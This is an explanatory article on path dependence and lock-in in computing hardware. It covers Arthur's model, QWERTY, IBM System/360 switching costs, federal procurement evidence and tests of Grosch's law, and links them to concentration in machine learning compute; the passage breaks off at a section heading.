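# Path dependence in computing hardware: minicomputers, mainframes and machine learning infrastructure

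## Mainframes, minicomputers and path dependence

Path dependence in computing hardware means that past purchases, programs and skills influence which computers people buy. An organisation rarely chooses a machine on price and speed alone. It already owns software that runs on one maker's equipment and employs staff who know that equipment, and it will often pay more or accept lower performance to keep using both. Large and small computers have competed since 1965, so there is a long record in which to look for this effect. The sales figures support a weaker claim than the common summary that small computers displaced large ones.

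A mainframe is a large, expensive computer that a whole organisation shares and specialist staff run. Until the mid-1960s, almost all computers on sale were mainframes. *Centralization/decentralization cycles in computing* (Peak and Azadmanesh, 1997), a study of US sales, puts the typical price between about $500,000 and $2 million, so the buyers were mostly large companies, government bodies and universities. IBM dominated this market, and from 1964 it did so with its System/360 family.

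A minicomputer is smaller and cheaper than a mainframe. Its makers sold it first to laboratories, factories and equipment makers, and later to company departments. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a young Massachusetts firm, announced the first successful one, the PDP-8, in August 1965. The IPSJ Computer Museum, a Japanese online museum of computing history, gives its price as $18,000, while Peak and Azadmanesh say about $25,000. Even a cheap mainframe cost at least twenty times either figure. The first buyers wanted the PDP-8 to control industrial and telephone equipment and to do scientific and engineering calculations. According to the museum, mainframes were unsuitable for this work. Business use began in the 1970s, once independent software firms started writing business programs for minicomputers. By then a third class of computer was arriving, the microcomputer, which has its processor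 on a single chip. Most people know it as the personal computer.

Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, has a similar contrast today between a few very large installations and many small ones. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many internal numbers, called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets those weights from data. Most training runs use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Computing power, which the field calls compute, is measured in arithmetic operations or hours of GPU time. The largest training runs need so much of it that few organisations can pay for them. Smaller research groups may therefore be shut out, and the history of mainframes and minicomputers might help in judging whether they will be.

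### Terms

David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which brought path dependence to wide attention among economists, applied the term to any sequence of changes in which remote events, including chance ones, can strongly influence the eventual outcome. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* describes a simple example, the width of railway track. Over half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. George Stephenson had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the early railways he built. Engineers have mostly preferred broader track ever since. The standard width can't be worked out from the costs and merits of railways today without knowing about the tramways.

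Such a choice persists partly because of increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. This can happen on the supply side, because makers learn to make it better or more cheaply, or on the demand side, because each user gains from having others to exchange with. A railway, for example, benefits more from a gauge that its neighbours share. Switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to change, and for a computer it includes rewriting software, retraining and disrupted work as well as the new machine. Lock-in occurs when leaving a technology would cost its users more than they would gain, even if a better one exists.

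### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), a working paper by the economist W. Brian Arthur, presented a model of increasing returns simple enough to work by hand. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected it over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses the technology that offers them the higher return at that moment. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology's return to the next adopter rises with the number of people who have already adopted it.

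Suppose an A-leaning adopter values A at 10 and B at 8, a B-leaning adopter values them the other way round, and each earlier adopter adds 1. Suppose also that anyone who faces equal payoffs follows their own leaning. If the first five arrivals lean A, A, B, A, A, the payoffs develop like this:

| Earlier adopters | A-leaning newcomer | B-leaning newcomer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 0 | A pays 10, B pays 8 | A pays 8, B pays 10 | Each follows own leaning |
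| A 2, B 1 | A pays 12, B pays 9 | A pays 10, B pays 11 | Each follows own leaning |
| A 3, B 1 | A pays 13, B pays 9 | A pays 11, B pays 11 | B-leaning newcomer is indifferent |
| A 4, B 1 | A pays 14, B pays 9 | A pays 12, B pays 11 | Both take A |

Once A is more than 2 adopters ahead, everyone chooses it from then on, because even people who prefer B do better with A, and each of them widens the lead. The threshold is the strength of the preference divided by the gain per earlier adopter, here 2 divided by 1. In the version of Arthur's figures that Puffert reproduces, the gain is 1 for every ten earlier adopters, so the lead has to pass 20.

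In this example, the order of arrival alone determines the outcome, because people's tastes stay the same. Of ten people, five lean towards A and five towards B. If three A-leaning people happen to come first, the other seven all take A. If three B-leaning people come first, everyone takes B. If the two kinds alternate, the market splits five and five.

To an observer who knows the adopters' tastes but not the order in which they arrive, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each adoption until one technology is 3 ahead, after which that lead can never shrink. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note, treats this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which two gamblers toss a fair coin until one is ruined. The earliest arrivals strongly affect A's chance of winning the market, which starts at one half, rises to two thirds if the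 first arrival leans A, and reaches five sixths if the second does too. The market locks in after nine adoptions on average. With a gain of only a tenth per adopter, the decisive lead is 21 and the average rises to 441 adoptions, so weak increasing returns leave a market open for much longer.

Under diminishing returns, each adopter makes a technology less attractive to the next (by using up the best sites for dams, say), so the lead keeps coming back towards zero and the market settles near half and half whatever the order of adoption. In Arthur's model, only increasing returns produce an outcome that nobody can predict from tastes and costs. That outcome may be a bad one, and a small subsidy cannot reverse it afterwards. A second table in Arthur's 1989 article shows how the outcome can be bad, using a case in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A gives the first adopters a payoff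 of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each newcomer compares 10 or more from A with 4 from the untried B and chooses A. A hundred people would have received 1,750 in total from B but only 1,450 from A.

Arthur acknowledged that his model assumes no firm owns or prices the technologies, adopters cannot wait and see, and payoffs depend only on past adoption. IBM and DEC, however, owned their machines, priced them and marketed them aggressively. The model's result that one technology must take the whole market also depends on returns that keep increasing. Arthur noted that if the gains level off, two technologies can share the market, as two kinds of cotton-spinning machine did until the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton. A laboratory that wanted to control an instrument and a bank that wanted to process accounts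 may have differed at least as much as those manufacturers did.

### The QWERTY dispute

Paul David's evidence for lock-in was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, from jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout now known as QWERTY. The layout was not well established at first. David estimated that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs soon appeared that avoided the jamming, some with a more sensible layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

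David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which its teachers adapted from the start to Remington's keyboard. After that, a machine was worth more to an office if typists already knew its keys, and a typist's training was worth more if most offices had the matching machine. Each new QWERTY typist therefore raised the odds that the next learner would choose QWERTY too. Manufacturers could also alter a keyboard cheaply, while typists could not easily unlearn one, so the manufacturers did the adapting. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence that the system was wrong, the article cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in 1932. According to those experiments, faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten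 days.

That last piece of evidence has not held up well. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing records and reported virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. The ergonomic studies they preferred put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both layouts and found Dvorak 4.0% faster. Puffert, who is sympathetic to David, accepts that the experiments David relied on were dubious, but cites an estimate of about 10% by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. QWERTY is probably a little worse than Dvorak, but not by enough to justify relearning to type.

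The original layout also looks less accidental than it once did. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, counted how often two consecutive letters in a 145,000-word text by Mark Twain would have adjacent typebars. This happened 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. Sholes had found a nearly optimal layout for a machine that jammed. But this explains only QWERTY's origin, and David never denied that it began as a cure for jamming. He claimed that it outlasted the problem. On QWERTY's persistence, Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never directly answered the argument about typing schools. They argued that typewriter makers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but didn't show that any did.

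Liebowitz and Margolis gave the more general reply in 1995 in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which distinguished three degrees of path dependence. They illustrated these with home video recorders, where VHS beat Sony's incompatible Beta format.

- First degree: the formats were equally good, so an arbitrary start had lasting effects and did no harm.
- Second degree: Beta turned out to be better, but nobody could have known it when the choice was made. People may regret such an outcome, but it was no mistake on what they knew.
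- Third degree: people knew, or could have known, that Beta was better, a workable way of getting it existed, and the market still ended up with VHS.

Liebowitz and Margolis hold that the first two kinds of path dependence are everywhere and pose no problem for standard economics. Only the third means that a market has failed, and they knew of no convincing case. They argue from Arthur's second table. Someone who knows that B will pay more in the end can buy the rights to it, sell it below cost to the first adopters and earn the money back from later ones. The owner of B can also outbid the owner of A, because B creates more value to share. (They put the total for B at 2,090, where the table gives 1,750, but the argument still holds.) The history of video recorders also supported their view, since an early lead did little to lock the market in against a product that buyers preferred. Sony's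 Beta had the American market almost to itself for two years, but VHS, which had a longer recording time, was outselling it within months of launching there in 1977.

Defenders of path dependence reply that their critics rule out third-degree cases by definition, because if every obstacle to change counts as a cost, almost any bad outcome becomes the best available. Puffert's strongest example is the small, badly braked coal wagon that British railways kept using until the mid-twentieth century. One historian estimates that larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, but hundreds of owners had legal rights in the old wagons, which were replaced only after the state had taken over the mines and the railways. Whether this is a third-degree case depends on what it would have cost to change the law sooner, which nobody has measured.

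Puffert's other objection matters more for computers. The three degrees rank outcomes by total wealth and leave out who gets it. Even when no alternative would have made society richer, early luck can partly determine which firm prospers and which disappears, and a small laboratory may be unable to afford the prevailing equipment.

### US computer sales, 1960 to 1996

Peak and Azadmanesh assembled 36 years of US sales of mainframes, minicomputers and microcomputers and converted them to 1982 dollars. Mainframes made up nearly the whole market through 1964, after which their share fell steeply and steadily. Their sales, however, grew by about $650 million a year until 1972 and kept growing, though less clearly, until about 1976. Mainframe sales therefore rose each year for the first ten years of the minicomputer, even though the falling share makes it look as if minicomputers displaced mainframes.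 Minicomputers mostly added buyers and uses in that decade, and the mainframe's share fell because the total market grew faster than mainframe sales.

The mainframe sales trend was flat from about 1976 through 1994, with large swings around it. Minicomputer sales grew fastest between 1976 and 1984, and some of that growth may well have come at the expense of mainframes. Sales totals cannot settle this because they do not distinguish minicomputers bought in place of mainframes from those sold to first-time buyers. Minicomputer sales peaked in 1984, when mainframes, minicomputers and microcomputers had nearly equal shares. Minicomputer sales then declined while mainframe sales rose to a peak in 1988. Mainframe sales fell sharply until 1993, as companies turned to networked microcomputers, and then recovered up to 1996, when the series ends. Microcomputers had been the largest class since about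 1990.

These figures are uncertain because agencies' counts of computer sales varied by as much as 40%, and Peak and Azadmanesh had to splice overlapping series to fill the gaps. They counted workstations as microcomputers, so some of the minicomputer's decline may be due to relabeling. The 1988 peak and the 1993 trough are deviations from a fitted trend, but they should follow actual sales closely because the mainframe trend was flat by then. The recovery is based partly on projected figures for 1996. Peak and Azadmanesh adjusted for inflation with the consumer price index, which doesn't reflect the fall in the price of computing. Because of that fall, mainframe customers were buying far more computing power even when sales in 1982 dollars were flat.

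These errors could not make a class that vanished look as if it had held its sales for twenty years. They matter more for the theory that Peak and Azadmanesh built on the figures, that computing alternates between centralised and decentralised periods. Two swings in 36 years, found partly by fitting curves to deviations from a trend, are weak evidence for a cycle.

Minicomputers won customers whom mainframes had never served and probably took part of the growth that mainframes would otherwise have had. But they were already in decline when mainframe sales peaked, so "displaced" is too strong a word for their effect on mainframes. It better describes what happened to minicomputers themselves, since by the end of the 1990s sellers of personal computers had taken over DEC and many other specialist makers. Arthur's model in its simple form, with one market and one winner, does not predict that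 large and small machines would coexist for thirty years. The question is whether each group of users chose a kind of computer, and stayed with it, because of the cost of computing, the money and skill already invested in one system, or needs so different that the machines hardly competed. The answer determines whether a few very large training runs could shut smaller research groups out of machine learning, or would leave them with work of their own, as the first buyers of the PDP-8 had.

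## IBM System/360: how one platform held business customers

Business users of mainframes had written many programs for their machines and mostly kept buying from one maker, IBM, which makes them a good case for studying the effect of past investment. This loyalty dates largely from 1964. Before then, a company that outgrew its computer usually had to rewrite its programs for the next one, even when both came from IBM, which was selling five product lines. On 7 April 1964 IBM announced a single family, System/360, to replace them all. IBM's own history lists six processor models in the opening range, the largest about fifty times as powerful as the smallest, and 54 peripheral devices such as printers and disk drives. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 7th* lists five models and 150 supporting products.

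The System/360 models differed considerably inside, but all ran the same instructions, so a program written for a small one would run on a large one. Customers could also keep their printers and disk drives when they changed processor. The project cost $5 billion over four years and made IBM's existing products obsolete, and some people at IBM thought it too risky. Customers ordered more than 1,000 machines in the first month. History of Computer Communications, an online history, puts IBM's share of the mainframe market in these years at 70 to 80%.

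### The cost of leaving

Suppose an insurance company installs a small System/360 in 1966. Its programmers write some of its billing and payroll programs in assembly language, which is so close to the machine's own instructions that the programs run only on that make of computer. They write others in COBOL, a business language that many manufacturers support, but even these are started with job control statements that work only with IBM's operating system. The company stores its customer records in IBM's formats, its operators learn IBM's procedures, and its clerks come to expect certain reports on certain days.

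By 1970 the company needs a bigger machine. If it buys a larger System/360, it can keep its programs, records and staff much as they are. If it buys from Honeywell, it must rewrite the programs, convert the records and retrain the staff, and probably run both computers side by side for a year or two so that customers still get their bills. Honeywell's machine therefore has to be cheaper by at least the cost of switching. That cost may grow as the company writes more programs for the IBM machine.

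The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, examined six purchases in which a federal agency had changed computer maker (GAO, 1980). In five of them, the old equipment was wholly or partly IBM's. The agencies had allowed for about $6 million of conversion costs when they compared bids, but conversion actually cost more than $56 million, including estimates for unfinished work.

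| Item | Agencies allowed for | Actual or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Converting programs | $2.1 million | $24.1 million |
| Running old and new machines together | $0.1 million | $20.0 million |
| Preparing the site and installing the machine | $2.5 million | $6.7 million |
| Training | $1.2 million | $5.4 million |

The Veterans Administration expected to convert 260 programs in 12 months, but the work took 26 months. During that time Congress changed the rules on benefits, so programmers had to alter the old programs and then make the same changes in those they had already converted. At an Energy Department centre in Washington state, a contractor estimated the cost of conversion from 18 sample programs out of about 1,000. The samples were tidier than the rest, and the software bill came to nine times the estimate.

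Switching suppliers was still sometimes worth the money. GAO reworked the six decisions with realistic costs and found that the existing supplier would have won two of them. The new supplier was still cheaper in one case, and in the other three the old supplier had dropped out, been disqualified or stopped making computers. Six purchases are too few to give a typical figure, and they all involved agencies that switched, so they leave out any agency that considered the cost and kept its supplier.

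In *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors* (1997), the economist Shane Greenstein identified operating systems and application programs as the main source of switching costs. He also pointed out that buyers partly chose how tied they became to a vendor, since managers who insisted on standard languages and good documentation made it cheaper to change suppliers later.

### System/370 and time-sharing

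System/360 had forced IBM's customers to switch to an incompatible system. Programs for the earlier 1400 series, a popular line of small business machines, ran on System/360 only through emulation, in which one computer imitates another. This wasted much of the new hardware's speed. When IBM was preparing the next generation, System/370, launched in 1970, chief executive Thomas Watson Jr. told employees, "We don't want to make the same mistakes twice." According to IBM, most System/360 programs ran on System/370 without change.

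Compatibility could have left IBM's customers with an ageing design. The original System/360 handled time-sharing poorly. In time-sharing, many people at terminals use one computer at once and each gets a quick response. Virtual storage makes this much easier. The computer divides each program into small pages, keeps only the pages in use in main memory and fetches the others from disk as needed, so programmers can write as if they had far more memory than the machine contains.

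IBM first offered virtual storage on a special model, the 360/67, for customers who wanted time-sharing. According to a special issue of IBM's staff newspaper (IBM, 1972), the model's time-sharing software was not directly compatible with IBM's main operating system, and the model had no successor, so its buyers had no upgrade path. In August 1972 IBM added virtual storage to the main System/370 line. Users could work as if they had up to 16 million characters of memory, and IBM told them that the vast majority of their existing programs would need little or no change. Another product, VM/370, made one machine behave like many, giving each user a complete System/370. IBM could now offer time-sharing to customers such as banks that did not intend to rewrite their accounting programs.

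### Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs

Switching costs explain why a customer stayed, but not why so few firms could offer a platform as good as IBM's. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) explained the scarcity of rivals with a theory that the economist John Sutton published in 1991. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest workable factory. The firm chooses the rest when it decides how much to spend on research, software, advertising or field engineers to make its product more attractive. Sutton called these chosen costs endogenous, and they have no natural upper limit.

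In a simple version of the theory, buyers spend a total of S, and N equally good firms compete by deciding how much to produce. Under standard assumptions, each firm earns S/N² above its production costs, and new firms enter until these earnings only just cover the sunk cost. If the sunk cost is 1 regardless of market size, a market of 16 has room for four firms and a market of 64 has room for eight.

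If each firm chooses how much to spend on quality, a larger market makes every firm spend more, because the sales a better product takes from other firms are worth more. If the cost of quality rises as quality to the power b, the number of firms that can survive, N, is given by (N − 1)²/N = b/2, whatever the size of the market. When b is 4.5, a product 10% better costs about 54% more to develop, and there is room for four firms.

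| Size of market | Firms, if the sunk cost is always 1 | Firms, if they choose their spending | Chosen spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 256 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All the growth in the market goes into higher spending. If making a product 10% better raised its development cost by only 29%, the market would have room for just three firms.

The result needs four conditions, and the mainframe business met them fairly well.

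- Sellers must be able to spend irrecoverable money on something buyers value. IBM spent it on component technologies, software, service and support.
- Enough buyers must respond to quality for the extra spending to win customers from cheaper rivals. A bank that could not work when its computer was down would pay for good support.
- Higher quality must not add much to the cost of each machine sold. An operating system costs about the same to write for a hundred customers as for ten thousand.
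- Buyers must want broadly similar things. If they don't, money spent on pleasing one group wins few sales in another, and specialists survive. Accounting departments in different industries had similar needs, while a laboratory's were quite unlike theirs.

The theory predicts a small number of large spenders, which fits the mainframe market, but it doesn't explain why one of them made most of the sales for decades. Bresnahan and Greenstein add that customers also invested heavily in the platform. A newcomer with IBM's budget could have matched IBM's machines, but it would also have had to persuade customers to give up their programs and persuade software writers to start again, and each had reason to wait for the others to switch first. As in Arthur's model, an early lead made the next sale easier. IBM also owned the leading technology and could keep improving it, as it did with virtual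 storage.

### What IBM's rivals tried

Burroughs, Univac, NCR and Honeywell each built a broad platform incompatible with System/360, and each found customers, mostly in specific parts of the market. According to Bresnahan and Greenstein, Honeywell and Univac sold to the federal government, particularly the military, and NCR did well in retailing and some banking work. Burroughs attracted buyers who liked its unusual way of organising memory. General Electric gave up and sold its computer business to Honeywell. A rival had to cover costs on IBM's scale with a fraction of IBM's sales, and in effect had to pay businesses already running System/360 to switch.

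Control Data aimed from the start at heavy scientific and engineering computing, a niche where customers cared about arithmetic speed and often wrote their own programs. This kept the company in business, but it had little to offer businesses that wanted help with payroll, and its spending on fast arithmetic did not make its machines more attractive to them.

Competitors that copied IBM's design let customers keep their programs and so avoid the cost of switching. RCA's Spectra series was compatible with System/360, and Amdahl, founded by System/360's chief architect, Gene Amdahl, later sold near-duplicates of IBM's large machines. But IBM still decided how the platform would change, and the copiers had to wait for its announcements and then catch up. RCA sold its computer business to Univac in the early 1970s. Amdahl lasted longer, and IBM's customers could use its prices to bargain, but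 its success still added to the number of people using IBM's platform.

### Evidence from federal purchases

Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, tested how much an installed base helped the incumbent when US government offices bought general-purpose mainframes from 1972 to 1983. Greenstein reconstructed the purchases by comparing successive inventories of federal offices. The study included only offices that had no mainframe or had mainframes from a single maker before the purchase, so that it was clear who the incumbent was.

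Industry surveys of private companies found that about 90% of IBM's customers bought from IBM again, against 60 to 80% for other makers. In the raw federal figures, however, IBM won a surprisingly low 56% of the next purchases at offices that had only IBM machines, while Honeywell kept 84% of its federal sites and Univac about three quarters.

One explanation was political. Under the Brooks Act of 1965, the General Services Administration supervised large computer purchases, and many people in the field believed the act's sponsor, Congressman Jack Brooks, used his committee to delay orders for IBM machines. Greenstein suspected a technical reason as well. Many agencies had bought 1400-series machines in the early 1960s, and they had to convert their programs whether they bought a System/360 or a Univac.

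To separate the two, Greenstein fitted a logit model to between 559 and 613 purchases from five makers, depending on how the study classed machines from RCA and General Electric. The model scores each maker for each purchase, based on what the office already had and what it wanted, and converts the scores into probabilities. Each additional point multiplies a maker's odds of winning by about 2.7. A system already on site added 2.84 points to its maker's score, unless the maker was IBM. For IBM the figure was 3.31 lower, but having a System/360 or 370 on site added back 2.36. If the five makers were otherwise equal, and ignoring smaller effects such as the age of the equipment, those estimates would give the following results.

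| Mainframe already on site | Change in that maker's score | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% |
| Burroughs, Control Data, Honeywell or Univac | +2.84 | 81% |
| IBM System/360 or 370 | +1.89 | 62% |
| Older IBM machines only | −0.47 | 14% |

IBM had a large advantage with federal buyers who already owned a compatible IBM machine, but none with those whose IBM machines were older and incompatible. Greenstein concluded that this break between product generations contributed at least as much to IBM's poor federal record as official bias did. The estimates put IBM somewhat behind the other incumbents even at System/360 sites, so some bias may remain.

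The study is good evidence that compatibility mattered, but weaker evidence of how much. An office with a System/360 in 1975 may just have liked IBM, and one that had moved from a 1400 to a 360 had already chosen IBM twice. Greenstein acknowledged that the data cannot fully separate switching costs from satisfaction with a supplier. The value of the equipment on site also did little to predict the next choice. This is odd if each additional program makes switching harder, but it would make sense if most of the cost of switching comes from changing operating system and retraining staff, which an office faces however much equipment it owns. *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors* (Greenstein, 1995) drew on the agencies' own conversion studies and reached a similarly cautious conclusion, that mainframes of the late 1970s had many of the features economists associate with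 lock-in but that other factors were also at work.

For most of the 1970s, federal offices also bought under rules that gave little weight to conversion costs. Private companies could count those costs in full, so the federal figures probably understate how firmly IBM held its business customers.

### Protection or exploitation

Economists have disagreed about whether IBM served customers well or overcharged them when they stayed because leaving was expensive. Much of the argument came out of an antitrust suit that the US government filed in January 1969, accusing IBM of monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. Among other things, the government objected to IBM charging one price for hardware, software and support together, which left little room for firms that sold only one of them. The trial began in 1975 and ran for more than six years. In January 1982 the Justice Department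 dropped the case as without merit, so no court ever decided it.

Meanwhile, in June 1969, IBM announced that it would charge separately for some of its programs and for training and engineering help, and it cut equipment prices by 3%. Historians disagree about how far the suit prompted the decision. Independent software firms could then sell to IBM's customers more easily because they no longer had to compete with programs that seemed free. Their products also gave businesses another reason to own an IBM machine.

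Bresnahan and Greenstein present two interpretations of the move from System/360 to System/370 without choosing between them. IBM may have efficiently preserved its users' investments, or it may have maintained a barrier that kept rivals out. The facts about customer loyalty fit both interpretations, so distinguishing them requires evidence of what customers paid.

Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, worked out what a seller can charge a customer who is tied to it. Suppose one supplier can deliver a computer for 100 and another for 110, and switching costs the buyer 30. If the buyer already uses the cheaper supplier and counts the switching cost when it compares bids, the rival cannot offer a total below 140, so the incumbent can charge almost 140. If the buyer commits to ignoring the switching cost, the incumbent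 has to bid just under 110. An office tied to the more expensive supplier does better to count the switching cost. It then pays just under 130, compared with 140 if it ignores the cost (110 to the cheaper supplier and 30 to convert). With these numbers, the government as a whole saves money by ignoring switching costs unless more than three quarters of its offices are tied to the more expensive supplier. GAO had assumed that agencies should always count them.

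In the model, a customer tied to an efficient supplier can pay a premium as large as its switching cost, even though nobody has behaved wastefully and the customer is right to stay. Whether IBM's customers paid too much overall also depends on what they received at the beginning. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, point out that sellers who expect to profit from tied customers compete hard to win them with low opening prices and special offers, which can make up for the later premium. System/360's first customers could choose among several makers, so IBM had to compete for them. By the late 1970s, a company with ten years of programs had much less bargaining power.

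The two readings may therefore describe different periods. *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2010) argues that IBM and its customers first gained a great deal from building on one shared platform, but that IBM's dominance later slowed progress because nobody could enter the same market directly. By then some customers wanted alternatives, which eventually came from firms that had started by selling to other kinds of user.

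## Grosch's law: the economic argument for large shared computers

Buyers in the 1950s and 1960s had a reason to prefer one large computer to several small ones, whoever made it, because large machines seemed to do more work per dollar. This claim is named after Herbert Grosch, who was the second scientist IBM hired, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert Reuben John Grosch*. In a 1953 article quoted in The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems*, Grosch wrote that a multiplication cost about four cents on a desk calculator, while the big new machines could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. His rule was that to make a calculation ten times cheaper, you must do it a hundred times faster.

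Under Grosch's law, a computer's power rises with the square of its cost. Suppose a $100,000 machine does one unit of work a day. A $1 million machine costs ten times as much and does 100 units. Ten of the small machines also cost $1 million, but together they do only ten units, a tenth as much.

Grosch's law is the case g = 2 of a general formula, power = k × cost^g, in which k depends on the technology of the year. If g is above 1, there are economies of scale, and large machines give more power per dollar. If g is 1, returns to scale are constant, and power per dollar is the same at every size. If g is below 1, there are diseconomies of scale, and small machines give more power per dollar.

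| Exponent g | Work of one $1 million machine, against ten at $100,000 | Price of one machine that does the work of those ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 times as much | $215,000 |
| 2 (Grosch's law) | 10 times as much | $316,000 |
| 1 (constant returns) | the same | $1 million |
| 0.8 (diseconomies) | 0.63 times as much | $1.8 million |

Under Grosch's law, ten firms that each needed a $100,000 computer could share one costing $316,000 and save $684,000, less whatever the sharing cost them. Time-sharing over telephone lines made this look practical in the 1960s. Enthusiasts foresaw a "computer utility" that would sell computing much as a power company sells electricity.

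Selwyn (1970), in the MIT doctoral thesis *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, asked whether the government should regulate such a utility. The Federal Communications Commission had opened an inquiry in 1966 into the links between computers and the telephone network. John Stuart Mill observed in 1848 that a single company could supply London's gas or water more cheaply than several with duplicate pipes. If computing was similar, competition would end in monopoly anyway, and the public would need protection from the monopoly. Selwyn thought computing was already necessary enough to justify regulation, so the case depended on its economies of scale.

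Designers also used the law. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Amdahl argued that twice the hardware in a single processor should give four times the performance. Two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware and give only 1.8 times the performance, which is less performance per unit of hardware than one processor alone.

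### Tests in the 1960s

The law began with little evidence. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalled plotting it on scrap graph paper in 1949 or 1950, with points ranging from logarithm tables to the early electronic computer ENIAC. The cost figures for the one-off machines were "the wildest kind of guesswork".

Kenneth Knight of Stanford published a far larger test in 1966, covering 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963. Knight estimated how many typical operations each machine could do per second, counting time spent waiting for input and output. To find out which operations were typical, Knight traced about 15 million instructions from scientific programs and over a million from nine business programs. Nobody could calculate what extra memory was worth, so Knight asked 43 engineers, programmers and other experts for their opinions. Knight measured cost as the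 number of seconds of machine time a dollar of rent would buy.

Knight then fitted a line to the logarithms of cost and power, with a separate shift for each period so that the yearly fall in the price of computing would not look like an effect of size. The exponent was 1.9 for scientific work and 2.2 for business work, and Knight concluded that Grosch's law held. A second study, of 63 computers from 1963 to 1967, found exponents of 2.5 and 3.1, an even greater advantage for large machines.

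Knight warned that the pattern might come from manufacturers' pricing policy, and that it failed for the most powerful machines. IBM's Stretch computer of 1961 did about 370,000 scientific operations a second, nearly nine times as many as the IBM 7074 of the same year. Under Grosch's law, Stretch should have done about three times as many operations per dollar as the 7074, but on Knight's figures it did about 770,000, against 820,000 for the 7074.

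The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) refitted Knight's data with modern software. The results roughly agreed with Knight's for the later computers, but for the earlier ones the exponent was 2.4 for business work and 3.6 for scientific work, where Knight had 1.9. The blog's author concluded that "one of us has made a big mistake". Knight had also assumed the same exponent for every year, and The Shape of Code reports that the results are not close to Grosch's law when the exponent can vary by year. The evidence for economies of scale in this period is therefore fairly good, but it does not favor the exponent of 2 in Grosch's law.

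Selwyn studied buyers' choices using records of nearly 10,000 computers in 119 manufacturing industries. The method came from the economist George Stigler, who reasoned that the plant sizes that survive competition must be the efficient ones. Selwyn argued that without economies of scale, a factory twice as large should need a computer twice as powerful. With economies of scale, the smaller factory would already have bought a bigger machine than its workload required, so the difference would be smaller. Selwyn found that where the leading firms' plants were twice as large, their industry's computers were only about 35% more powerful. This is consistent with economies of scale, but it could also mean that computing needs grow more slowly than factory size. Differences between industries explained only about 40% of the variation in computer size.

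### Tests after the minicomputer

By the late 1970s buyers could choose among many kinds of small computer. In *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems*, Cale, Gremillion and McKenney (1979) predicted a system's price from several hardware characteristics and dismissed single measures such as Grosch's law as too simple to be meaningful. They found that prices were stable and predictable in the market for large general-purpose computers, but neither stable nor predictable in the separate market for small business computers.

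Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, sorted computers into groups by size and power and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. An example with four invented machines illustrates how both findings can be true.

| Machine | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Small minicomputer | $100,000 | 1 |
| Large minicomputer | $200,000 | 4 |
| Small mainframe | $1 million | 4 |
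| Large mainframe | $2 million | 16 |

Within each class, twice the money buys four times the power, as Grosch's law predicts. But $1 million buys either five large minicomputers with a total power of 20 or one small mainframe with a power of 4. A single line fitted to all four machines has an exponent of 0.72, which would suggest diseconomies of scale. A buyer in this market does best to choose the cheaper class and then the largest machine in it.

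Kang, Miller and Pick (1986), in *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, extended Ein-Dor's analysis and found that the exponent differed between classes and that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. Whether a machine was an IBM or IBM-compatible model also helped explain its cost, which would make sense if customers were paying partly to keep their existing programs.

Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, concluded that returns to scale were constant and no longer increasing, so a company could not expect cheaper hardware from either central or scattered computers. Kang (1989), in *Computer hardware performance*, analysed purchase and lease prices and found no economies of scale among mainframes and superminis (the largest minicomputers) from 1981 to 1985. Barron (1992), in *Some new results in testing for economies of scale in computing*, reanalysed systems available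 in 1985 and added a new set from 1988. The 1988 data showed statistically significant diseconomies, meaning that a dollar bought less computing power on a larger machine.

### How the statistics shaped the answer

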